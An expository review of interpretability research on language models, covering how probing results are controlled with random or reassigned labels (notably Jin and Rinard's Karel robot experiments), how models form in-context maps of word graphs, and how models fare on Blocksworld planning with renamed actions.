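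*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that random labels test only the probe. Its method, which uses a trained prompt to get the labels from the model, scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. Judged by that gap, known as selectivity, it would be the worst of the methods compared, although another test in the paper ranked it as the most selective. The model's activations contain each word's identity, which is enough to look up its random label. A high control score may therefore partly reflect information in the model as well as what the probe has learned.

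### What current studies shuffle

Control tasks are still a standard baseline, and the interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as one. Researchers now often adapt the random labels to rule out a particular shortcut.

In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) probed the unembedding matrix of Pythia-160M, a small open model, for 35 broad word categories, such as nouns for animals. A probe could exploit differences in length or frequency that might exist between animal nouns and other words. They therefore compared each probe with one given only such surface properties, with probes for random sets of tokens matched on those properties, and with probes trained on labels shuffled among similar tokens. By training step 512, 33 of the 35 categories exceeded the 95th percentile of both the matched-random and the shuffled-label results, and by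 step 1,000 all 35 did.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* used probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a chain of reasoning would recover the correct answer. The probes could use position as a shortcut, because early positions succeeded more often than late ones. One control gave all activations at the same position a single random label, which a probe could learn from position alone. Another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but broke any link between the labels and individual activations. All 50 probes at the main layers scored higher than this second control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

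Neither control would detect a probe that computes the answer from a record of the input. *Refit the Probe* (2026) comes closer to addressing this problem because it studies tasks with a changing state, such as parity, where the state is whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Its control swaps whole histories of states between sequences. For parity, the control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%.

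Each swapped history is real but comes from a different sequence, so even a perfect record of the current sequence doesn't help predict it. A probe that computed the parity from the recorded ones and zeros would score 100% on the real labels and 50% on the swapped ones, and so would a probe that read a parity already computed. To distinguish the two, the control needs labels that can be worked out from the same record using different rules.

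### A robot that follows short programs

Jin and Rinard built such a control for the robot programs described earlier. The programs are written in Karel, a teaching language, and steer a robot around an eight-by-eight grid that may contain obstacles and markers. Of the five commands, "move" takes the robot one square forward unless an obstacle blocks the way, "turnRight" and "turnLeft" rotate it by 90 degrees, and "putMarker" and "pickMarker" add and remove markers on its square. Jin and Rinard left out Karel's loops and conditionals, so each command runs once, in order.

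They generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands and ran each on five random grids. Each training text contained the five starting grids and their final grids, followed by the program. They trained a transformer with 350 million parameters to predict the next token in these texts. To test it, they gave it only the grids, and it had to write a program that turned every starting grid into its final grid. By the end of training, it succeeded on 92.4% of 10,000 new sets of grid pairs.

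Jin and Rinard saved a copy of the model about every 4,000 training steps. They recorded each copy's activations as it wrote a program, averaged them over all layers, and ran the program to find where the robot would be after each command. They trained probes to predict a simplified version of the robot's situation, which they call the abstract state. It consists of the direction the robot faces, its position relative to where it started, and whether there is an obstacle in front of it.

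They combined the three accuracies into one score, the semantic content:

semantic content = (a_direction × a_position × a_obstacle)^⅓.

Semantic content is the geometric mean of the three accuracies, which a single poor score pulls down more than it would an ordinary average. After the first command of a program, for example, the linear probe was right about the direction 46.7% of the time, the position 85.0% and the obstacle 73.7%, for a semantic content of 66.4%.

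The "current" state is, unusually, the robot's state after the command that the model is about to write. The probe has to predict this state from the activations that the model uses to choose the command. The model has not yet received the command as input, so the probe depends partly on what the model is going to write. The state after the last command already written counts as one step in the past.

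For the first half of training, the model wrote repetitive programs, at one point nothing but nine "pickMarker" commands, and about 10% of them were correct. Its programs then became more varied, but accuracy only reached about 25%. Most of the improvement came in the last quarter. Over the second half of training, semantic content rose with the share of correct programs, and a linear fit explained 82% to 90% of the variation, depending on the probe.

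The model could not have recalled all these states from training. Every training program had at least six commands, so the training text never showed the grid after only one to five commands. A two-layer probe still gave the correct position 93.3% of the time after one command and 74.9% after five.

### Two new sets of meanings

None of this rules out the syntactic record hypothesis, under which the activations contain only the starting grids and a list of commands, and the probe interprets them. Testing it requires new meanings that a probe could work out from the same list, so random labels are unsuitable.

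Jin and Rinard therefore set two conditions for a proper control. The new meanings must be ones the language already has, reassigned to different commands, so a command can't come to mean "jump three spaces diagonally". The commands must also combine as before, one after another from the same starting grid. Jin and Rinard tested two reassignments.

| Command in the program | Original meaning | "Flip" | "Adversarial" |
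|---|---|---|---|
| pickMarker | pick up a marker | pick up a marker | turn right |
| putMarker | put down a marker | put down a marker | turn left |
| turnRight | turn right | turn left | move |
| turnLeft | turn left | turn right | turn right |
| move | move | move | turn left |

For example, suppose a robot starts facing north on an empty grid and runs the program "turnRight, move, turnLeft". The table gives the robot's position as the number of squares east and north of its start.

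| After | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| turnRight | (0, 0), facing east | (0, 0), facing west | (0, 1), facing north |
| move | (1, 0), facing east | (−1, 0), facing west | (0, 1), facing west |
| turnLeft | (1, 0), facing north | (−1, 0), facing north | (0, 1), facing north |

The model wrote the same three tokens with the same activations in every case. Only the states that the probe has to predict differ. In MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve*, Jin calls the setting with exchanged meanings a "Bizarro World".

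### How well the new probes did

The new probes did worse in every case. The figures show semantic content in the current state at the end of training, in per cent, and the gaps are in percentage points, as Jin and Rinard report them.

| Probe | Original | Flip | Adversarial | Flip gap | Adversarial gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| One-layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 | 2.3 | 12.4 |
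| Two-layer | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 | 1.7 | 6.2 |

Gaps also appeared when the probes had to predict states one or two commands earlier or later. Jin and Rinard reject the syntactic record hypothesis on this evidence. They add that the flip gap was close to zero in the first half of training, when the model wrote nearly the same program every time and a probe could memorize either set of meanings. The control thus seems to remove the probe's own contribution. They argue that the larger adversarial gap is expected if the activations contain the original states, because those are harder to convert into adversarial states than into flipped ones.

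The size of the effect calls for some caution, because the best flip probe scored 80.6%, against 82.3% for the original. MIT News nonetheless describes the new probe as "unable to interpret" the model. The statistical support is also uneven. Jin and Rinard used roughly ten saved copies of the model from the second half of training to test whether each gap grew as the model wrote more correct programs. Of the 30 regressions, 22 met their criterion for a significant relationship, a p-value below 0.05 with at least half the variation explained. Five had p-values above 0.05, including the one for the two-layer probe's adversarial gap for the current state (p = 0.169).

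The failed regressions don't show that those gaps are zero, because a gap can be real without tracking the model's progress. But the successful regressions are weaker evidence than they seem, because successive copies of the model from a single training run are not independent observations.

### A mirror image and a harder task

The flipped route is a mirror image of the original unless an obstacle gets in the way. A probe that can read the original state from the activations can convert it to the flipped state if it also has the axis, north–south or east–west, along which the robot initially faced. If the robot started out facing north or south, the conversion swaps east and west; otherwise it swaps north and south. If the program contains an even number of turns, as about half of random programs do, the robot faces the same way under both sets of meanings, so its direction needs no conversion.

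A linear probe cannot in general make a conversion that depends on the starting direction, but a probe with hidden layers can. The gap should therefore shrink as probes get stronger even if the model represents the original states, so the fall from 5.9 to 1.7 points is not in itself evidence for the syntactic record. This also leaves the control with little power, because both hypotheses predict a gap near zero when the probe is strong enough.

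The adversarial meanings have the opposite defect. Two commands now mean "turn right", two mean "turn left" and none handles markers, so the exchange is not one-to-one. Four of the five commands turn the robot, compared with two under the original meanings. If all commands are equally common, someone who doesn't know the next command can guess the robot's next direction correctly 60% of the time under the original meanings, by guessing that it stays the same, but only 40% of the time under the adversarial ones. A probe working from a bare list of commands would also have more turns to add up. Some adversarial gap is therefore likely even if the syntactic record hypothesis is true.

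Jin and Rinard accept part of this point in an appendix, where they note that some distributions of programs may be easier under one set of meanings than the other. They offer this to explain why the adversarial gap fluctuated early in training and was often negative. Their breakdown by feature is also consistent with this point. In a version of the experiment with the final grids hidden, the linear probe's adversarial gap two commands into a program was 25.4 points for direction, the feature that the extra turns make harder, compared with 3.6 for position and 1.0 for obstacles.

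### Hiding the final grids

The text also favours the original meanings, because it includes the final grids, which Jin and Rinard computed with those meanings. The model needs information about these grids to choose its commands. If the activations retain some of that information, a probe can use it to help locate the end of the original route, and the robot is close to that point one or two commands earlier. The flipped and adversarial routes end at other positions, which the text doesn't show.

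The version with hidden grids removes this clue. Jin and Rinard replaced each final grid with an empty one and had the model read the program that generated the example instead of writing its own. The most useful comparison is for the state after the last command the model has read, because the model can hardly predict the next command without the final grids.

| Probe | Original, grids shown | Flip gap | Adversarial gap | Original, grids hidden | Flip gap | Adversarial gap |
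|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 64.4 | 4.5 | 9.7 | 60.5 | 0.7 | 9.1 |
| One-layer | 83.6 | 1.9 | 10.1 | 79.8 | 0.3 | 15.1 |
| Two-layer | 85.6 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 82.5 | 0.1 | 4.8 |

The probes read the original states almost as well as before, but the flip gap nearly disappeared. We would expect this result if the model kept only a record of the commands. Jin and Rinard reply that the flipped states are a very demanding baseline, because one can often infer them from the original states. They also note that the linear probe's flip gap, though small, still grew with the model's accuracy, and that the adversarial gaps stayed large.

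The mirror-image argument supports their reply for the probes with hidden layers, but the linear probe's gap also fell, from 4.5 points to 0.7, even though linear probes should find the conversion hard. Much of the original flip gap may therefore have come from the final grids. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the experiment changed the source of the programs as well as the grids, and the empty grids were unlike anything in training.

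### A reassignment of equal difficulty

A second paper deals with several of these problems. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, state when a set of alternative meanings is a fair baseline, and say that the baselines in the 2023 version of their earlier work do not qualify. Let acc(A, B) be the accuracy of a probe for meanings B on a model whose training data came from meanings A. M stands for the original meanings and M′ for the alternative. The alternative is a valid baseline if

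acc(M′, M′) ≥ acc(M, M) and acc(M, M′) ≥ acc(M′, M).

The alternative must be at least as easy to read as the original, whether or not the model's training matches the probe's meanings.

What one wants to know is whether training on the original meanings made the model's activations better suited to them, which is the difference acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M). Measuring it directly would require training a second model. The second condition makes that unnecessary. Since acc(M′, M) is at most acc(M, M′), the difference must be at least

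acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′),

which is the gap between two probes on the same model. The first condition gives the same guarantee with the roles of the two meanings reversed.

If the alternative is a one-to-one exchange of equally common commands, training data generated under M′ are the original data with the commands relabelled. acc(M′, M′) then equals acc(M, M) by the symmetry between separately trained models. If the exchange swaps two commands, it is its own inverse, so the second condition also holds with equality. Neither equality is guaranteed for the adversarial meanings, because they are not one-to-one.

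For the new experiment, the researchers rotated the meanings of three commands, so that "turnRight" meant turn left, "turnLeft" meant move, and "move" meant turn right. The marker commands kept their meanings, so the number of turns in a typical program did not change. They also replaced the final grid in each probe example with the starting grid, which removed the clue about where the original route ends.

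The gaps remained positive for linear, one-layer and two-layer probes. For states six to ten commands into a program, which the model had seen as final grids in training, the one-layer probe scored about 48% and beat the alternative by about 12 points. The two-layer probe scored about 51%, with a gap of about 15 points. For earlier and later states, which the model had never seen in training, the scores were higher, at about 52% and 58%, but the gaps were only about 4 and 7 points, so a higher probe score did not mean that more of it came from the model.

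Unlike the flip gap, these gaps were larger with the stronger of the two nonlinear probes. Swapping only "move" and "turnLeft" gave almost the same results, so the gaps do not depend on the three-way rotation. These results are better evidence against the explanation based on a neutral list of commands than either of the original reassignments.

The gap shows that training on the original meanings shaped the activations, but it does not prove that the model stores the robot's full state. The model might instead store a list of the commands, with those that matter more to the task encoded more clearly, or partial results such as the number of squares moved since the last turn. Either could make the original meanings easier for a probe to read than the new ones.

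The method also needs a realistic alternative set of meanings. For a robot language, one can say exactly what the training text would have looked like if "move" had meant "turn right". Jin and Rinard doubt that anyone can do this for parts of speech, since it is unclear what English would look like if "dog" were an adverb. They conclude that a probe's score is inherently biased when a task has only one possible set of right answers.

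*Before the Choice* (2026) takes a related approach to planning, but changes the situation instead of the meanings. Two states lie on a path the model has decided against. In one version, the first state leads to a reward and the second to a dead end. In the other, this is reversed. The available labels and the model's choice stay the same, so a probe that always outputs the same state will be wrong on one version. The paper does not claim to rule out reconstruction by the probe. In one exploratory check, a control that did not use the activations at the moment of decision still reached accuracies of up to 1.00.

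### Readable states that the model may not use

Even if the comparison were fair, a gap in probe accuracy would not show that the model relies on the state when it writes a program. Rinard told MIT News that this was an open question, which the experiments "are not designed to answer". Answering it would require interventions like those on Othello-GPT. Researchers would edit the model's representation of the robot's position and check whether the next command changes to match.

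Such tests can fail where a probe succeeds. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters as they counted items in a list. A linear probe recovered the running count at every depth tested. But changing the count along the probe's direction at the end of the prompt almost never changed the models' answers. The answers did not depend on the count the probe had found, at least in that place and form.

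Large pretrained models may also delay computing the state. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested models on texts in which a series of operations changes the contents of several boxes. Probes did not find a consistent representation of all the boxes in Llama-3.1-70B. Probes for a single box's contents after each operation were 85% accurate overall, but only 15% of the objects they predicted to be in a box were there, and they missed about half of the objects that were. Most objects are absent from most boxes, so a probe can reach high accuracy by usually predicting "absent". The paper concludes that the model combines the information about a box only after a query about that box appears in the text.

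Before the question, the activations would hold something much closer to a syntactic record than to a running state. One could test this by swapping the meanings of two operations, such as putting an object into a box and taking it out, and training probes on activations from before and after the question. If the paper is right, the gap in probe performance between the original and swapped meanings should be close to zero before the question and appear only afterwards.

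## Familiar words given new roles in pretrained models

A pretrained model already has lexical associations for the words in a relabelled task. The words' new roles may be unrelated to those associations, as when "apple" is a neighbour of "sand" and "math", or may contradict them, as when Monday is put next to Thursday. If the model's activations still come to follow the new arrangement, the model must have taken it from the prompt.

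### Grammar without word meanings

An older way to separate structure from lexical associations is to replace familiar words with invented ones. Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously" (1957) is grammatical but makes no sense, and Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky" is full of made-up words. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) used such sentences to test probes that other researchers had cited as evidence that language models learn syntax.

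The two probes predict a sentence's parse tree, which links each word to the words it depends on. In "dogs chase cats", both nouns link to the verb, so the nouns are two steps apart. The structural probe estimates the number of steps between every pair of words, and its score is the rank correlation between its estimates and the true distances. The perceptron probe chooses a whole tree, and its score is the percentage of links it gets right.

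Hall Maudslay and Cotterell trained both probes on ordinary English, using activations from the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. They then tested the probes on parsed English sentences in which invented words replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Each invented word had the same grammatical form as the word it replaced, including details such as singular or plural, so the correct parse tree stayed the same.

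Every probe did worse on these sentences. The perceptron probe's score fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points across the three models, though on BERT it was still 20.4 points higher than that of a probe on fixed word vectors. With the structural probe, BERT's lead over a baseline that always predicts the most common tree for a sentence of that length shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's shrank from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from linking each word to the next.

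The probes had therefore relied partly on word meanings. A probe that has learned that dogs often bark can link "dog" to "barks" using little grammatical information. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell concluded that earlier work may have overestimated BERT's knowledge of syntax, but not that BERT lacked such knowledge. The probes were trained only on activations for real words, so the drop in performance could reflect a weakness in the probes. A fairer test would also train them on invented words, but there were too few of them.

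The new sentences also weren't an exact relabelling, because the replacements were random and one English word could become different invented words in different places. The models also probably split many of the invented words into several tokens. Later experiments on newer models avoid both problems by keeping ordinary words and changing only the relations between them.

### Words on a grid

In *ICLR* ("in-context learning of representations"), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 common nouns at random on a four-by-four grid. They generated a list of words by a random walk, moving from each word to a horizontal or vertical neighbour, and the model had to continue the list with a neighbour of the last word. The nouns have no obvious connection to one another, so the model can't tell from its training which of them are neighbours. Any other placement of the same nouns gives an isomorphic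 task.

Park and colleagues also used a ring of ten words and a hexagonal lattice of 30 words. For the ring, they listed random pairs of neighbours instead of a continuous walk. Most of their results come from Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, but they found similar patterns in its instruction-tuned version, in Llama-3.2-1B and in two Gemma 2 models. They measured accuracy as the total probability the model gives to valid neighbours.

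The researchers averaged each word's activations over the most recent 50 tokens and plotted the averages along their first two principal components, the directions in which the averages vary most. With enough context, the 16 points formed a recognisable grid. In the ring task, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6, as their meanings would suggest, but on opposite sides at layer 26, matching their positions on the ring. The grid was somewhat distorted, with wider spacing in the middle, because a random walk visits the central words more often.

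The amount of context a model needs before its representations reflect the words' new roles varies a good deal. *Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B showed only part of a 16-word ring after 200 tokens but a clear ring after 1,400. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in four other models the geometry fitted best at context lengths from 100 to 1,600 tokens, depending on the model, the graph and the prompt format. Park and colleagues found that accuracy rose slowly, then much faster, and that this change came later for larger graphs.

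### Measuring the fit with Dirichlet energy

A plot in two dimensions can mislead, so Park and colleagues also computed the Dirichlet energy,

E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where hᵢ is the average activation vector for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours in the graph and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar vectors. Dividing by the same sum over all pairs, neighbours or not, gives a normalised energy that doesn't depend on the overall scale of the vectors.

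Suppose four words form a ring in the order "apple", "sand", "math", "car", and their vectors lie at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. In the first layout, the words go around the square in ring order. In the second, "sand" and "math" are swapped.

| Pair | Neighbours on the ring? | Squared distance, first layout | Squared distance, second layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple, sand | yes | 1 | 2 |
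| sand, math | yes | 1 | 1 |
| math, car | yes | 1 | 2 |
| car, apple | yes | 1 | 1 |
| apple, math | no | 2 | 1 |
| sand, car | no | 2 | 1 |

The formula counts every pair twice, once in each order, so the energy is 2 × 4 = 8 in the first layout and 2 × 6 = 12 in the second. The sum over all pairs is 16 in both, which gives normalised energies of 0.5 and 0.75. On the four-by-four grid, 24 of the 120 pairs are neighbours. Vectors unrelated to the graph would therefore have a normalised energy of about 0.2, while vectors arranged in a flat, evenly spaced grid would have 0.0375.

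A model could bring the unnormalised energy to zero by giving every word the same vector. Park and colleagues ruled this out by standardising the vectors, which left the curves similar but noisier. They also proved that if the vectors minimise the energy without collapsing, their first two principal components reproduce the graph's spectral embedding, a standard way to draw a graph from its connections. In practice, the cosine similarity between the principal components and the spectral embedding was about 0.95 for the grid, 0.94 for the ring and 0.75 for the hexagonal lattice.

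The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb quickly. Park and colleagues inferred that the model first reorganises its representations and then uses them to predict valid moves. As a preliminary test, they shifted the last word's activation along the leading principal components to the position of another word. On the ring, the model's top prediction was a neighbour of that other word 61% of the time with two components and 77% with three, compared with 20% without the shift. On the grid, the figures were 57%, 68% and 17%. The components thus have some effect on the output, but Park and colleagues describe the causal link as incomplete.

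### Shuffling the days of the week

The days of the week already have a strong order, and earlier work had found that language models represent them in a circle. Park and colleagues arranged the seven days in a ring in shuffled order and gave Llama-3.1-8B random pairs of neighbours from it. At layer 21, the first two principal components still showed the calendar order. The shuffled order appeared in the third and fourth components, and the Dirichlet energy fell as the context grew only in those two components.

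The predictions changed more completely than the geometry. At first, the model predicted according to calendar order, but it soon stopped doing so, and with enough examples it mostly predicted neighbours on the new ring. The old order still accounted for most of the variation in the activations, even though it no longer determined the answers. A researcher who plotted only the first two components would have wrongly concluded that the model had not learned the new order.

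### Copying successors

A model can also do well at graph tracing without any map of the graph. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the walk, then "bird" is a neighbour of "apple", so repeating it the next time "apple" appears is always a valid move. Park and colleagues considered this possibility. If each token is a random choice among n words, the probability that a given word has already appeared in a context of l tokens is

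1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ.

With 50 words, the chance of at least one earlier appearance is 64% after 50 tokens and 87% after 100. The model's accuracy followed neither this curve nor a similar one that requires two earlier appearances. Both curves assume perfect copying, so the mismatch does not rule out imperfect copying that becomes more reliable as pairs recur.

Arditi (2026, *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*) tested a specific mechanism for copying, the induction circuit, which combines two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads add information about the preceding token to each token's activations. Induction heads then find the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token and raise their probability of coming next.

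Arditi ranked all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B by how strongly they showed each pattern on repeated random text. He then disabled the highest-ranked heads during grid tracing.

| Heads disabled | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 |

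Without the 32 induction heads, the model lost most of its accuracy, but the grid was still visible in the activations. The grid disappeared without the previous-token heads. Arditi therefore proposed that the geometry is a by-product of copying. In a random walk, the previous token is always a neighbour, so previous-token heads mix each word's vector with those of its neighbours. He tested this on 16 random vectors by adding to each the average of its neighbours' vectors. A single step produced a clear grid.

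Suppose the words form a long ring and each starts with a unit vector perpendicular to all the others, so that every pair has a squared distance of 2. After one mixing step, the squared distance is 1 between neighbours, 2.5 between words two steps apart and 3 between words further apart. The Dirichlet energy falls, although the calculation only combines each word's vector with those of its neighbours.

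Arditi acknowledges that real attention heads transform the vectors they copy, and that this explanation does not account for timing. Previous-token heads work from the start of the text, but the grid becomes clear only after many tokens.

### What new assignments can rule out

Giving the words new places on the graph in every trial prevents a model from relying on links stored in its weights. This would not settle the dispute, because neither an induction circuit nor neighbour mixing depends on which word goes where.

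A related experiment with images has the same limit. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to classify images whose labels changed at random in every sequence. The models could find the answer only from the labelled examples in that sequence, and all four designs tested came close to 100% accuracy. But a model can solve the task by matching the new image to an earlier one and copying its label. Success with fresh labels therefore shows that a model has learned from its context, but not that it has learned more than which label went with which image.

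Kowalyshyn and colleagues tried to distinguish copying from a representation of the whole graph by giving Llama-3.1-8B alternating stretches of walks on a grid and on a ring. When the two graphs used the same 16 words in equal proportions, both shapes appeared in the activations, in perpendicular sets of directions. They argue that copying would have produced a single blend of the two. Their numerical measure gives less support than their plots do. For the ring, their version of the normalised energy rose from 0.785 to 0.828 as the context grew, although a better fit should have lowered it.

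Kowalyshyn and colleagues also took two prompts that ended in the same word, one from each graph, and replaced the final activation in one with that of the other. When they did this at late layers, the model's predictions switched almost entirely to the graph that the new activation came from. These predictions included links that had never occurred in the prompt receiving the activation, which they present as evidence against copying. But the prompt that supplied the activation was a walk of 1,400 tokens, long enough to contain each of its links dozens of times, so its final activation could already have contained next words copied from that walk.

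The effect of adding a single vector, the average difference between grid and ring activations, is harder to explain in this way. Adding this vector recovered 45% of the difference in predictions between the two graphs, while random vectors and vectors from shuffled labels had almost no effect. But the vector had much less effect on links absent from the prompt. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and a representation of the graph probably operate in parallel.

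*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) ran a cleaner test with a hidden four-by-four grid. Each node could produce any of four words, chosen at random at every visit, so each link between two nodes allowed 16 word pairs in each direction. The experimenters left some of these pairs out of a 2,048-token context and then inserted them in a test sequence. The model predicted them successfully, even though it had no earlier instance to copy.

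Plain copying cannot do this, but a modest extension might. Words from the same node have the same neighbours, so neighbour mixing would give them similar vectors. An induction head that matched similar vectors as well as identical words could then retrieve the words that followed a related word. In that case, the geometry would be a by-product of copying but would still help the model generalise.

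### Using the graph for something else

Lepori and colleagues asked whether a model that has formed such a map can use it in a different task. They studied Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 (13 billion) on grids and lines of 16 and 25 words. For each test, they used 1,000 random assignments of words to positions and chose the context length at which the activations fitted the graph best.

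The first test kept the original task but changed where the walk appeared. In one version, the walk was part of the model's own reply, and the model continued it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to give the next word in its reply, a few formatting tokens later. The models did well in the first version and poorly in the second, even though their activations reflected the graph as well or slightly better in the second. Extending the context to 1,500 tokens did not help.

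This result fits the copying explanation. An induction head matches the current token to its earlier occurrences. When the model continues the walk directly, the current token is the last word of the walk. If formatting tokens come first, the current token is one of those, so the simple form of copying has nothing to match.

In the second test, called adaptive world modelling, the model was given the walk and then up to ten examples of a rule such as "move two steps down", written only as pairs of words. It then had to apply the rule to a new word. For a one-step rule, the answer is among the words that followed the new word in the walk, and picking one of its neighbours at random would be right about a third of the time on a grid and just over half the time on a line. For a two-step rule, the correct word never directly follows the new word.

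The models struggled with nearly every combination of graph and rule. Their best grid results, about 40%, were for the one-step and two-step rules on the 16-word grid. Guessing could account for much of the two-step result. That grid has only eight valid two-step pairs, and the prompt showed six of them, which used 12 of the 16 words. A model that ruled out those words and the one in the question would have three left, and could guess correctly a third of the time without knowing anything about the grid.

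Accuracy was usually much higher when the prompt gave each word's coordinates explicitly, and some models exceeded 75% on the 16-word grid, so the rule itself was not the main difficulty. Lepori and colleagues found a more likely cause in the activations. The models' vectors for the same words reflected the graph less well in the examples than in the walk, so the graph structure represented in the walk was only partly carried over to the examples, where the models needed it.

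They also tested four reasoning models from 2025, which write out intermediate steps before answering: Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. With walks or lists of pairs of length 1,500, some did fairly well on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when given the coordinates, and usually recognised that a walk came from a grid when asked to describe its structure. But a description counted as correct even if it put the words in the wrong places, so these descriptions don't show that the models had a usable map. Newer reasoning models may do better.

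### Teaching a model to use its map

Examples of the whole task can reduce the gap. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) put up to 32 complete demonstrations before the question. Each contained a walk, some examples of the rule "move two steps right" and the correct answer. The demonstrations were in effect relabelled copies of the task, with the same fruit names as the question assigned to different nodes, so the model could not copy an answer from one to another. Lepori and colleagues had tried three demonstrations that kept the same words in the same places, and accuracy had stayed low.

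In three Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, accuracy on all five graphs rose with the number of demonstrations and then levelled off. Other model families also improved. Demonstrations helped even when they came from graphs of a different shape, so part of the benefit must come from learning what kind of task it is.

Matsutani and colleagues then tested whether the models had formed a better map. They trained a linear probe to place neighbouring words close together in two dimensions, or in four for a grid whose opposite edges join up. The probe identified neighbours about equally well with no demonstrations and with 32, and the normalised Dirichlet energy of the words in the walk hardly changed.

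However, the map's position in activation space did change. A probe trained on activations from prompts with demonstrations could not decode the graph from activations without them, although the words kept roughly the same positions relative to one another. Similarly, a probe for one mOthello language failed on another.

To test whether the models used the map, Matsutani and colleagues removed it by projecting out the directions the probe used, retraining the probe to find any remaining graph information, and repeating the process. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions, keeping the size of the change the same. Removing the map reduced the probability of the correct answer more than removing random directions did, and the difference was larger with demonstrations. With demonstrations, the words in the rule's examples also matched the graph better, and the models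 attended relatively more to the walk. Lepori and colleagues had found that the map failed to carry over at these points.

Matsutani and colleagues caution that greater use of the map explains only part of the improvement. Demonstrations may also teach a model to rule out words that have already appeared as answers, the same shortcut that could account for much of the 40% above. The researchers report gains on other tasks, including Othello and the ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a model infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids. But they scored the puzzles by the share of correct cells, and copying the input grid gets 51% of cells right on the first version and 57% on the second.

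A pretrained model can organize familiar words into a new map that can be read easily with a linear probe, yet make little use of that map. In the Qwen3 models, the map was as readable without demonstrations as with 32, so a poor map cannot explain why the models failed without them. The difference was whether later parts of the computation used the map. Even with demonstrations, it is uncertain how much they used it, because no one has yet separated the map's contribution from that of elimination.

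## Planning problems with renamed actions

Planning problems test whether a model can use newly assigned meanings, because a plan either reaches its goal or fails. The most common test is Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a hand moves blocks one at a time between a table and stacks. Researchers have given its actions misleading names, such as "attack" for "pick up", and meaningless ones, such as random strings of letters. Early language models almost always failed when the actions were renamed. Reasoning models do much better, and one study has tracked a reasoning model's activations as it worked on these problems.

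### One plan in two vocabularies

Blocksworld has four actions. "Pick up" takes a block from the table and "put down" returns it, while "unstack" takes a block off another block and "stack" places it on one. The hand can hold only one block, and it can take a block only if that block is clear, with nothing on top. Mystery Blocksworld, which Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps these rules but renames the actions and the facts they depend on. A clear block has "province", a block on the table has "planet", an empty hand is "harmony", holding a block is "pain", and a block on another block "craves" it.

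In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) give models the same example in both vocabularies. Blocks A and B start on the table, with C on top of A. The goal is to have B on A and A on C.

| Step | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Situation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack C from A | feast C from A | the hand holds C |
| 2 | put down C | succumb C | all three blocks are on the table |
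| 3 | pick up A | attack A | the hand holds A |
| 4 | stack A on C | overcome A from C | A is on C |
| 5 | pick up B | attack B | the hand holds B |
| 6 | stack B on A | overcome B from A | B is on A, and A is on C |

The plan cannot start with "attack A", because "attack" requires its object to have province, and A lacks province while C craves A. "Feast C from A" gives A province but ends harmony, which "attack" also requires. "Succumb C" restores harmony, so "attack A" becomes possible at step 3. A solver can work this out from the definitions without thinking of blocks.

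The two prompts also differ in how they explain the rules. The ordinary one uses everyday sentences about blocks and a hand, while the disguised one lists the facts that each action requires, creates and removes. A gap in scores between them may therefore partly reflect the wording of the rules.

### Scores under new names

In 2023, GPT-3 solved none of 600 problems with misleading names, and InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions, solved seven. Later models without long reasoning still struggled. On Kharlapenko and colleagues' 300 four-block puzzles, GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 92% with the ordinary names to 18% with misleading ones such as "attack", and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 40% to 2%. The success rate of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, fell from 96% to 35%.

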